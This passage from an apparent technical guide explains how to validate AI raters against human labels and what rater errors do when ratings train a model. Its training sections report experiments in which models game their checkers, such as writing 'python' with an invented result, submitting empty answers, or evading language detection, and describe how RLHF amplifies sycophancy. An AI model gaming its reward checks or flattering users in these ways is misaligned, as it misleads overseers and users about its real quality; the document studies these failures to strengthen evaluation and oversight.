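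Fiedler (2026) studies this failure in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. When a team corrects a new model's accuracy with an old model's error rates, the result is too high by

[true accuracy × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true accuracy) × difference in specificity] / J,

where the differences are the new model's figures minus the old one's, J belongs to the old model, and the true accuracy is the new model's. In the example, this is −0.5 × (−0.2) / 0.6, or about 0.17.

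In Fiedler's simulations, one model was 5 points more accurate than the other. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was further from the truth on average than the raw ratings, and its confidence intervals contained the true gap less often.

Fiedler then compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. The raters, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A third of the questions served as the calibration set, using the answer key instead of human labels.

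On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. But the raters accepted only about 75% of its correct answers, compared with 98% or 99% of Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 had a J of 0.18 and 0.53. The table shows Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Mistral Large as rater | Gemma 4 31B as rater |
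|---|---|---|
| True lead | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Raw AI ratings | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered, separate samples | 14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) | 13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |

The raw ratings favoured the wrong model. The shared correction roughly doubled the error with Mistral Large and increased it by more than half with Gemma 4. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered method favoured the right model but overstated its lead. This method relies mostly on the labeled questions when the rater is this weak, so the most likely explanation is that the single random third of questions used for calibration happened to suit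 Gemma 3.

These raters were unusually weak, partly because of the study's design. Fiedler asked them whether the reasoning was sound and sufficient, but the answer key recorded only whether the final letter was right. A rater that correctly rejected bad reasoning was therefore marked wrong if the final letter happened to be right. A rater that could see the final answer would probably have a higher J, so the same mismatch between models would cause less error.

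Still, a higher J does not ensure that the shared correction is accurate. On the mathematics questions, where J ranged from 0.40 to 0.67, the two models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one rater and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in J between the models, with a confidence interval, before sharing a calibration set. In mathematics, the calibration set was so small that this check found no significant difference and could not rule out a harmful one. Sharing can also be unsafe when the difference in J is zero. If the new model's sensitivity is 10 points higher and its specificity 10 points lower, J doesn't change. But with a J of 0.6 and a true accuracy of 50%, the corrected figure is again 17 points too high. A team should therefore compare sensitivity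 and specificity separately, and ask whether the plausible differences are small enough to accept for the decision it is making.

Lee and colleagues justify reusing calibration data by assuming that the rater's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. This is reasonable when the rater compares a final number with an answer key, because the model's style then has little influence. It is also reasonable when the same model answers new questions of the same kind and only its success rate has changed. The assumption is least safe when a stronger model replaces a weaker one, because Zhou and colleagues found that raters tend to miss more of a stronger model's mistakes.

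Lee and colleagues also discuss a weaker assumption, that error rates need only be constant among items with similar features, such as length. A team would then correct each group separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise allows error rates to vary between groups of outputs. Grouping helps if the groups capture whatever makes the rater treat the models differently.

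The assumption can also be tested. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calibrate a rater on one system, then label a small sample from each new system to check whether the average error is still zero. In their experiment, the calibration carried over to three other systems but scored a fourth, deliberately unhelpful system far too high. The reference ratings came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that the check can catch a large error but doesn't show that it brings AI ratings into line with human ones. A small sample can also miss an error of a few points, which would matter when two models have similar scores.

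### How many human labels this saves

With the best weight, the saving depends on the squared correlation ρ² between the AI and human ratings. If people label n of N items, their labels are worth as much as

n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

labels without an AI rater. With 100 labels among 1,000 items and a ρ² of 0.4, that is 100 / 0.64, or about 156. Even an unlimited supply of AI ratings would raise it only to 167, so running the AI on more items soon stops helping.

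In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6 in the simulations. At that level, each human label is worth about one and a half labels used without the AI rater. Below 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.43, the AI rater isn't worth using. The formula still predicts a small gain there, but the gain was only 6% in the least favourable simulations. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and never fewer than 15.

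The kappa figures are a poor guide when failures are very rare. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, a rater with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity has a ρ² of about 0.03. Its ratings would reduce the number of human labels needed in a random sample by about 3%, though the rater could still be very useful for deciding which answers people should read.

The correction is needed even when agreement is high. In Arawjo's simulations with ratings from 1 to 5, tests on raw AI scores produced the most false findings when agreement with people was around 0.8 to 0.9. A rater that agrees this well has little noise, so even a small bias towards one condition looks statistically significant.

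A rater's bias can also hide a real effect. In an example Arawjo constructed, new instructions improved a chatbot's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the AI rater favored long answers. The rater's raw scores fell by 0.08 points. People then labeled 15 random items under each set of instructions, and the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points (0.53 to 2.32). The rater's agreement with people was 0.83, so checking agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

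The labeled items must not be ones the team used to improve the rater's prompt, because the rater would do better on those than on new items and the correction would be too small. When a team compares models on the same questions, people should label every model's answer to each sampled question.

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the AI rater judges answers no more accurately than the model being tested answers questions.

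For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. A rater catches all ten mistakes but also rejects ten correct answers, so it is also right 90% of the time. Its ρ² is 0.44, so it reduces the number of human labels needed by at most 44%. This is a favourable case, because a rater with the same accuracy that missed some of the mistakes would save less. In the experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

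This limit matters most for a developer testing its newest model, since no better model may be available as a rater. It doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering. A rater that can run a program or consult an answer key may be far more accurate than the model it judges. The strongest rater in the table of margins has 95% sensitivity and specificity. When the model it judges is right half the time, combining its ratings with human labels makes each human label as informative as about five human labels used alone.

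### Sending uncertain items to people

None of these corrections changes the verdict on an individual answer. If an AI rater passes a harmful answer, people can't identify it from the overall harm rate. To improve individual verdicts, people have to check the answers the AI is most likely to get wrong.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let an AI rater decide which of two answers is better only when its confidence is above a threshold. They use a calibration set to choose the threshold, starting with a very high one and counting how often people disagree with the verdicts the rater would give. They then calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate. As long as the bound is below the chosen limit, they lower the threshold and repeat the check, so that the rater decides more cases.

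Suppose the limit is 10%. If people disagree with 12 of 200 verdicts, the upper bound at 90% confidence is about 9%, so the threshold is acceptable. If they disagree with 15, the observed rate is only 7.5%, but the upper bound is about 10.5%, so the threshold is too low. Allowing for chance in this way guarantees that, in at least 90% of calibration sets, the chosen threshold will keep disagreement on new items of the same kind within the limit.

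The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the rater will then decide few cases. Jung and colleagues found that models were overconfident about matching the human majority. To correct this, they showed the model a few preferences from one person before asking for its verdict, repeated this with examples from four other people, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On one set of chatbot answers, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its actual agreement with people from 21.7 to 9.5 points.

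They also arranged three models from cheapest to most expensive. Mistral-7B judged each pair first, GPT-3.5 took the pairs on which Mistral's confidence was too low, and GPT-4 took what remained. If GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. On pairs of summaries, with 500 calibration labels and a target of 90% agreement, the system decided 55.7% of the pairs and reached the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 never reached the target when it judged every pair. Accepting GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 90% reached the target in 42% of the splits.

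These models are old, and newer raters might decide more cases. The experiment did nothing further with the 44% of cases left undecided, but a team could send them to people, who would label those cases plus the 500 used for calibration.

The guarantee covers average agreement, so a rater can meet it and still miss harmful answers. If 2% of answers are harmful, a rater that confidently passes everything meets a 90% agreement target without sending any answers to a person. A safety team should instead limit the share of harmful answers among those the rater passes. To show with 95% confidence that this share is below 0.2%, people would have to read about 1,500 randomly chosen passed answers and find none harmful.

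*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues, 2024) used an AI's confidence to decide which human ratings to replace. In one task, raters judged whether two descriptions of a piece of code were similar. When the AI replaced half of one person's ratings, selected by its confidence, agreement among the raters didn't change significantly. But three people had rated each item, so this saved only about a sixth of the human work, and the lack of a significant change doesn't establish that the AI's ratings were as good.

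In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) use predicted performance, rather than confidence, to decide which of a reward model's training labels should come from people and which from an AI. They start with about 10,000 comparisons that both people and an AI have labeled. They train reward models on different mixtures of these labels, then train another model to predict a reward model's performance from its mixture. The system picks the mixture with the best predicted performance.

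The chosen mixtures of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone, and the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Miranda and colleagues found that human labels helped most on certain kinds of prompts, such as those that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Choosing items by how much human labels help differs from choosing those the AI rater is least certain about, because the rater can be confidently wrong and some uncertain items may make little difference to training. However, the system needs many items with both kinds of label before it can save any human work.

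### Checking what the rater passed

When people read only the answers that an AI rater flags, they don't see the harmful answers it misses, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when doctors give the reference test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes published a standard correction in 1983.

The correction requires people to check a random sample of the unflagged items and weight each one by the number of items it represents. Suppose an AI rater flags 500 of 10,000 answers, and people read all 500 and confirm that 300 are harmful. They also read a random tenth of the other 9,500 and find 10 harmful answers among those 950. Each of the 10 represents ten answers, so the rater missed about 100 harmful ones.

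| | Flagged answers only | All checked answers, unweighted | All checked answers, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 300 of 300 | 300 of 310 | 300 of 400 |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| Harmless answers passed | 0 of 200 | 940 of 1,140 | 9,400 of 9,600 |
| Specificity | 0% | 82% | 98% |

Simply pooling the checked answers is nearly as misleading as ignoring the unflagged ones. Flagged answers make up a third of the checked answers but only 5% of all answers, so the pooled figures make the rater seem better at catching harmful answers and worse at passing harmless ones than it is. Using those figures in the Rogan–Gladen correction would give a badly wrong harm rate.

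The weighted sensitivity is still uncertain because it depends on only 10 discoveries, but checking a larger share of flagged answers makes the overall harm rate easier to measure. In this example, people read 1,450 answers and estimated a harm rate of 4%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. A simple random sample would have needed about 3,000 answers for the same margin. So even where AI ratings add little to a random sample, using them to choose which answers people check can halve the human work.

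The same weighting works if people check items with uncertain AI ratings more often than items with confident ones. Chen and colleagues give a general form, in which the team divides each human correction by the item's chance of selection. Every item must have some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for errors on a kind of answer that people never check.

The random checks also have to continue after the team starts relying on the rater. If the rater flags half as many answers from a new model, the model may be safer, or its harmful answers may be harder for the rater to recognise. The team can't tell which from the flagged answers alone, so people need to check a random sample of the answers the rater passed.

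## What rater errors do when the ratings train a model

Medical researchers can measure a blood test's errors once, on a representative sample of patients, and expect similar errors in later patients of the same kind, because the test doesn't change the patients' blood. That expectation doesn't hold when ratings train a model, because the model moves toward whatever the rater rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

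Suppose an AI rater scores answers as people do, except that it adds half a point for every extra 100 words. If a model's answers are all between 180 and 220 words long, this bias moves scores by only 0.1 points either way, and a researcher would hardly notice it in a validation study. Suppose also that people take off 0.2 points for every 100 words of padding. Each 100 words of padding still raises the AI's score by 0.3 points, so training pushes the model to write more. When its answers reach 800 words, the AI's average score has risen by 1.8 points and the human average has fallen by 1.2. The rater hasn't changed, but its error is much larger on the long answers the model now writes.

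### Random errors weaken the learning signal

Most experiments on rater errors in training use problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The checker can be an answer key, software tests or an AI rater. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. It then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

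In this field, a false positive is a wrong answer that earns a reward, and a false negative is a correct answer that doesn't. Suppose a rater makes each mistake at random, 20% of the time. Correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong answers earn 0.2, so the gap between them is 0.6 instead of 1. In general,

gap in average reward = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate = J.

Subtracting the average removes the 0.2 that correct and wrong answers both earn, which leaves a learning signal 0.6 times as strong. This factor is Youden's J again. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps the factor at 0.6 if half of the attempts are correct, but lowers it to about 0.41 if one in ten or nine in ten are correct.

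Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. If p is the share of wrong answers, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then in their simplified model of GRPO

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)².

If J is positive, however small, wrong answers gradually disappear, provided that the model sometimes gets the problem right initially. If J is zero, nothing improves, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. Random errors therefore affect how fast the model learns but not whether it eventually improves, as long as the rater is better than chance. Rad and colleagues also trained a small model to write Python code with noise added to the rewards. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

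The derivation assumes that the rater's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If the rater also rewards any wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, the model can raise the false-positive rate by using the phrase more often. If 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at first, J is 0.99 and the rater looks nearly perfect. If the model starts using the phrase in every answer, the rater rewards every answer, J falls to zero, and the model can no longer learn from the ratings.

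### An experiment with deliberate errors

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what such errors do by adding them to a perfect checker. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A computer can calculate the right answers, so they could track each model's true accuracy alongside its rewards. Each training step used 64 problems with four attempts at each, and a full run had 500 steps.

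Some of the errors were random. Others followed a rule, such as rejecting correct answers that used a common piece of mathematical formatting, or rewarding any answer that contained a particular word. The researchers distinguished four outcomes:

- In ideal training, the checker makes practically no errors and accuracy rises steadily.
- In delayed training, accuracy rises more slowly but reaches a similar level.
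- In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stops well short of that level.
- In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero.

The table shows how often the trained models answered new problems correctly on a single attempt. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo 16.2%.

| Errors added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rewards a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
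| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with the common formatting | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rewards answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues classify the random errors as delaying learning, but when half of OLMo's correct answers received no reward, it was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. The formatting rule did almost no lasting harm because the models stopped using that formatting and then learned normally.

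Rewarding near misses caused a plateau. By about step 50, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer, so all four attempts at a problem usually received the same reward and training stopped pushing the model toward more exact answers.

The two words had very different effects because they belong to different ways of answering. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" mostly then did the sum properly. A model that learned to write "python" produced what looked like computer code, followed by an invented result. For the sum above, one such result was −33.054 instead of the correct 79.637.

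To measure this difference, the researchers calculated each phrase's conditional advantage. They compared the perfect checker's score for each answer containing the phrase with its scores for the other attempts, then averaged the differences. A negative value means answers with the phrase tend to be worse than average. They then trained OLMo about 60 more times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

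| Rewarded phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Phrases that were common at the start of training and tended to appear in bad answers caused collapse. For example, "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem. Rarer phrases that tended to appear in bad answers usually disappeared, because the model was also rewarded for correct answers without them. Phrases that tended to appear in good answers spread with those answers and led to plateaus.

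The checker's error rate at the start of training therefore didn't predict the outcome. Rewarding half of all wrong answers at random lowered scores by 3 to 6 points, while rewarding a phrase found in an eighth of the answers left the model unable to do the task. In another test, the researchers rewarded near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, which halved their range. This checker made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the errors now pushed the model's answers in one direction.

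A very high error rate could also be fairly harmless. One checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and at first almost all correct answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated words that made the language-detection software misjudge its English. Training then continued with a longer delay.

The same error can ruin training for one model and have no effect on another. A version of Qwen that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, so rewarding the word did not affect it. The rule also stopped affecting the original models when the checker applied it only half the time. Writing "python" then earned 0.5 on average, which is less than a model earns by doing the arithmetic once it is right more than half the time.

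The main results held in repeated runs, with two other training algorithms, and with a 32-billion-parameter model. But the errors were artificial and the task was simple. A real AI rater is likely to have several weaknesses at once, and they won't all be known.

### Evidence from other raters and tasks

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors made by checkers and AI raters used for training. Its findings mostly match those of the arithmetic experiment, but random errors were more harmful than the theory suggests.

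When researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a J of 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning rather than collapse.

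Even when random errors only slow learning, a developer with a fixed budget ends up with a worse model. In the Python experiments by Rad and colleagues, a J of 0.3 reduced the final score from 20.8 to 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives, and to 14.6 when most were false positives. Extra training doesn't always make up the difference. Training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and it settles where the rewards balance that penalty. When errors weaken the reward signal, it settles closer to the original model. In one study with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

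Real AI raters also have errors that models can learn to exploit. In one study in the review, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock phrase, which the AI rater approved. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the model began submitting empty answers, which the rater accepted. In both studies the model found the weakness through ordinary training, though people can also attack AI raters deliberately.

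Some systematic errors don't lead to exploitation. One set of software tests accepted some faulty programs, which raised the training rewards by about 8 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The model apparently couldn't produce the kind of fault the tests accepted on purpose. Wrong answer keys affected accuracy more. When researchers replaced correct answers with a model's own mistakes, accuracy fell by 1.5 points if 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points if all of them were.

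Accuracy measured before training only roughly predicted how well the trained model would do. In one comparison, AI raters with 81% accuracy or less made a model worse, and those with at least 92% improved it. But in another, a model trained with a far more accurate answer checker scored only 0.8 points higher than one trained with an ordinary checker.

A rater's accuracy can also change as the model improves. One study used a weak AI rater to check medical answers against lists of criteria. Early in training, 39% of the criteria it newly counted as met were not actually met, and that share later rose to 65%. A stronger rater showed no such trend. Another study rewarded a model for matching the majority answer among its own attempts. The accuracy of those rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the rewards kept rising. Few studies measure such changes directly, and most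 test a rater once on a fixed set of answers, so Gupta and Joshi treat declining accuracy as a hypothesis for raters that have a trusted answer key.

The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. None trained agents on long tasks. The reliance on Qwen is a problem because Qwen models can improve for reasons unrelated to the rewards. Random rewards raised one mathematical Qwen model's score on a popular benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards, while models from other families gained little or got worse. Some researchers suspect that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark's questions before. The finding that training can tolerate 40% reversed rewards comes from a related Qwen model on the same benchmark, so other models may need much cleaner ratings.

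### Which systematic errors do damage

Some systematic errors have no effect on training, so these results don't show that systematic errors are always worse than random ones. If a rater adds the same amount to every score, the error cancels out in both GRPO, which subtracts the average score, and the usual formula for reward models, which depends only on the difference between two scores.

What matters in training is whether the error varies with something the model can change.

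| Rater's error | Effect on a measured average | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Every score 1 point too high | 1 point too high | None |
| Every score for a legal question 1 point too low | Too low if the test includes legal questions | None if training compares answers to the same question |
| Random noise | Very small with many answers | Slower learning |
| Half a point extra per 100 words | Depends on the length of the answers | Longer answers |

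The model doesn't control which questions it gets, so it can't learn to exploit an error that depends only on the question. Such an error can still do harm, because a model whose rater rejects every answer about law learns nothing about law. The model does control the length, language, tone and format of its answers, so it can learn to exploit errors that depend on those. A theorem in *On Training in Imagination* (2026) makes the same distinction for a simpler training algorithm. Averaging over more attempts reduces the effect of noise but doesn't remove the effect of a systematic error if the total error changes with the model's behavior.

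A fixed offset can do harm when the model controls how many ratings it receives. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop, then added a fixed offset to its reward. The robot's true performance got worse, although training seemed to continue normally. This is probably because the robot earned a reward at every moment until it fell, so the offset changed how much it gained by staying upright. An AI agent could similarly gain from taking unnecessary steps if its rater scored each step a little too generously.

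Some experiments compare small errors with large ones, though they seem to compare systematic errors with random ones. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on human comparisons of two answers, with labels from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). What they call systematic noise moves a label by one level. Even when they moved every label, the reward model picked the better answer about 85% of the time on a standard benchmark, the same as with clean labels. Its accuracy fell to 80% when they replaced a quarter of the labels with random ones, 76% when they replaced half and 53% when they replaced all of them.

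But Afsharrad and colleagues moved each label up or down at random, so the errors had no consistent bias. They were also too small to reverse which answer a label preferred, whereas a random label favors the worse answer three times in seven. The experiment shows that reward models tolerate small, random errors about how much better an answer is. It didn't test consistent bias, and the researchers didn't use the reward models to train anything.

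A rater's error can even speed up learning. According to the theory in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can get stuck for a long time on mediocre answers that earn a moderate reward, and a rater that scores those answers too low can steer the model away from them. The paper supports this with controlled experiments, but a developer would have to know which answers are mediocre to use it.

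### Are human labels safer?

Supporters of AI labels can argue that human labels are noisier, and that noise slows training. Lambert (2025), in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a rule of thumb that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias". Lambert also says that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent.

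*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) reports some figures that fit the part about noise. The AI labeler judged each pair of answers 32 times. On average, 91.9% of its votes matched its own majority when it judged helpfulness, and 88.1% did when it judged summaries. Two people who compared 50 pairs for each task agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs and 60% of the summary pairs.

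These figures measure different things on different pairs. An AI labeler that makes the same mistake 32 times is perfectly consistent, and two people can disagree because their tastes differ. Noise in human ratings can still be a serious problem. If the two people's disagreements came from independent errors about which answer most people prefer, 60% agreement would mean that each person picked the right answer about 72% of the time, giving a J of about 0.45. At 80% agreement, J would be about 0.77. An AI labeler with a higher J and no exploitable errors would be better for training.

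Human ratings are "low-bias" in this rule only relative to AI ratings. Lambert also warns that people tend to favor long answers, certain formats and answers that flatter them, and that these preferences easily pass into the trained model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyzed how this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score such answers higher. Training then increases the share of agreeing answers. In the simplest case, where every agreeing answer scores g points more than every correcting one, the new share is

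s × e^(βg) / [s × e^(βg) + 1 − s],

where s is the original share and β is how strongly training pursues reward instead of staying close to the original model. If s is 20% and g is 0.5, the share rises to 29% when β is 1, 65% when β is 4 and 97% when β is 10. A small preference in the labels can become a very strong one in the model. If the original model never agrees with false claims, the share stays at zero.

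The theorems describe idealized training that reaches the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the original model. Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments, some using data to which they had added bias. They found that reward models often scored agreement higher, and that the difference in scores predicted which way behavior would shift.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests another systematic error in human labels. People who spend long periods labeling distressing material may start to prefer different answers, perhaps more emotionally comforting ones. If many raters' preferences shift in the same way, collecting more labels won't cancel the shift. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain, according to the paper, comes from people who moderate harmful content,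 and there is little about people who compare chatbot answers.

Human labels have an advantage when raters have different biases, because these partly cancel. A single AI rater applies the same bias to every label, and adding more AI raters helps less than it seems, since they share many errors. But standard training on human feedback also depends on an AI rater, the reward model, and the trained model can exploit its errors even if every human label was right.

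### Checking a rater during training

A team that uses a rater to measure outputs can validate it on a representative sample of them. When the ratings will train a model, the relevant outputs don't exist yet at the time the team chooses the rater. The team therefore has to look for rater errors that the model could learn to exploit, and keep checking the rater as the model changes.

Before training, the team can edit answers in ways that shouldn't affect their quality, such as making them longer, more confident or more agreeable, and see whether the rater's scores change. It can also have the current model write many answers to each question, pick the one the rater scores highest, and ask people to compare it with a randomly chosen answer. Shapira and colleagues prove that picking the highest-scoring answer increases unwanted behavior in much the same way as training does, so this comparison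 is a quick way to preview the effects of training. If the top-scoring answers score far higher than the random ones but people don't prefer them, training on that rater is likely to go wrong. The preview can miss weaknesses in the rater that the current model's answers almost never trigger.

During training, people need to check new outputs from the model being trained. For example, at each of three points in training, they could read 200 of the answers that the rater approves.

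| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the rater approves | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Approved answers that people confirm | 95% | 80% | 55% |
| Answers that are both approved and confirmed | 47.5% | 64% | 52% |

The rewards rise throughout training, but the model is at its best halfway through. With 200 answers, the margin of error on the human confirmation rate is about 6 percentage points halfway through and 7 at the end, small enough to detect the decline. People should also read some of the rejected answers, in case the rater has begun to reject good ones.

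The usual signs that training is going well don't replace these checks. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems, some of which had consistently wrong solutions. Its training error fell and levelled off as it should, but its accuracy on the type of problem with wrong solutions declined.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting false positives and false negatives separately, on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking a trusted score alongside the training reward. Lambert similarly advises collecting preference labels on outputs from the current model or a close relative, and notes that Llama 2's developers collected theirs in 14 stages. A team can use each new batch to check the reward model and retrain it.

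If a check reveals a problem, adding a few trusted ratings may not be enough to fix it. Egashira and colleagues used the perfect checker for some training steps. Using it every 10th step mostly turned plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it every second step. If people did this checking, they would have to rate 64,000 answers in a run of that size. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. It would be cheaper to stop training, return to an earlier version of the model and fix the rater.

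The people who do the checking also need enough time and, where possible, independent facts to check against. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a model trained against an AI rater learned to write answers that the stronger AI rater used as the trusted reference also overrated. Hurried people could make the same mistake, particularly if they share the preference for agreeable answers that the reward model learned from earlier human labels.

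## Claims that AI labels equal human labels

A developer who writes that AI labels are as good as human labels may mean label parity, where an AI rater gives the same labels as people, or outcome parity, where a model trained on AI labels performs as well as one trained on human labels. The two claims need different evidence, and either can be true when the other is false.

Medicine also tests accuracy and patient outcomes separately. An accuracy study compares a new test's results with a reference standard. In an outcome trial, researchers randomly assign patients to care guided by the old or new test and count how many get better. A less accurate test can do equally well in such a trial if, for example, it is cheap enough to repeat often.

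Low cost can make up for less accurate AI labels in the same way. Suppose that in 80% of comparisons people pick the answer most users would prefer, that an AI rater does so in 75%, and that both make their mistakes at random. Youden's J is then 0.6 for the people and 0.5 for the AI. The number of labels needed to detect a small difference in quality is proportional to 1/J², so the team needs 1.44 times as many AI labels as human labels. If each AI label costs a tenth as much as a human label, the larger set is still much cheaper.

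Conversely, an AI rater may match people on 99% of pairs and still ruin a training run if the other 1% reward a habit that the model can learn, as the previous section described. Outcome parity also doesn't show that the rater can measure a model's behavior accurately. A model trained on an AI rater's labels might be excellent even if the same rater would overestimate the model's rate of harmful answers by a factor of two.

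### Six questions from medicine

Medical journals ask researchers to report accuracy studies using STARD 2015, the checklist from the first section. An extension, STARD-AI, covers diagnostic tests that use AI. These checklists help readers see what the researchers did, but a complete report can still describe a bad study. Reviewers judge quality with QUADAS-2. They use it to assess how the researchers chose the patients, how they carried out the new test and the reference standard, and whether they left any patients out of the analysis. They also check whether the patients and tests match their own question. QUADAS-C extends QUADAS-2 to studies that compare two tests, which is closer to the usual situation of an AI rater and the people it might replace.

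Nobody wrote these tools with AI raters in mind, but they translate into six questions.

1. Which items did the study use? A random sample of real outputs supports a claim about everyday use. A set of clear-cut examples doesn't, because of the spectrum effect.
2. Which people provided the human labels? Readers need to know their number, their expertise and how long they spent. They also need to know whether the study compared the AI with single people or with a majority.
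3. Who had seen what? People should label items without seeing the AI's verdict or knowing which model wrote the answer. The team should also test the rater on items that it didn't use to choose the rater or write its prompt.
4. Did the team fix the margin beforehand?
5. Which errors did the rater make, and where? The report should separate misses from false alarms, for each kind of item and each model.
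6. Does the tested use match the intended one? A rater that can grade single answers may still be unable to rank two similar models.

### A study that treated its AI rater as a diagnostic test

Afrasyab's July 2026 study of overconfident medical answers is a useful example to follow. It follows the principles of STARD-AI and related guidelines, with the AI rater as the index test and clinicians as the reference standard. Four models answered the same kinds of clinical question twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that told them to list missing evidence and hold back if they had too little evidence to answer. Afrasyab chose the main outcome and the main AI rater, GPT-5.4-nano, in advance.

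Three physicians then rated samples of the answers without knowing the model, the prompt or any AI rating. In a sample of 120 answers, the physicians rated 6.7% unsafe by majority vote, while GPT-5.4-nano rated 44% unsafe. Afrasyab also had Claude Sonnet 5 rate 3,534 answers. The two models' ratings differed on 1,162 of these, about a third, and GPT-5.4-nano had rated 1,147 of those unsafe. The physicians then reviewed a second sample of 90 answers, chosen to include many of these 1,147. They agreed with Sonnet's rating on all 46 disputed answers that they could assess.

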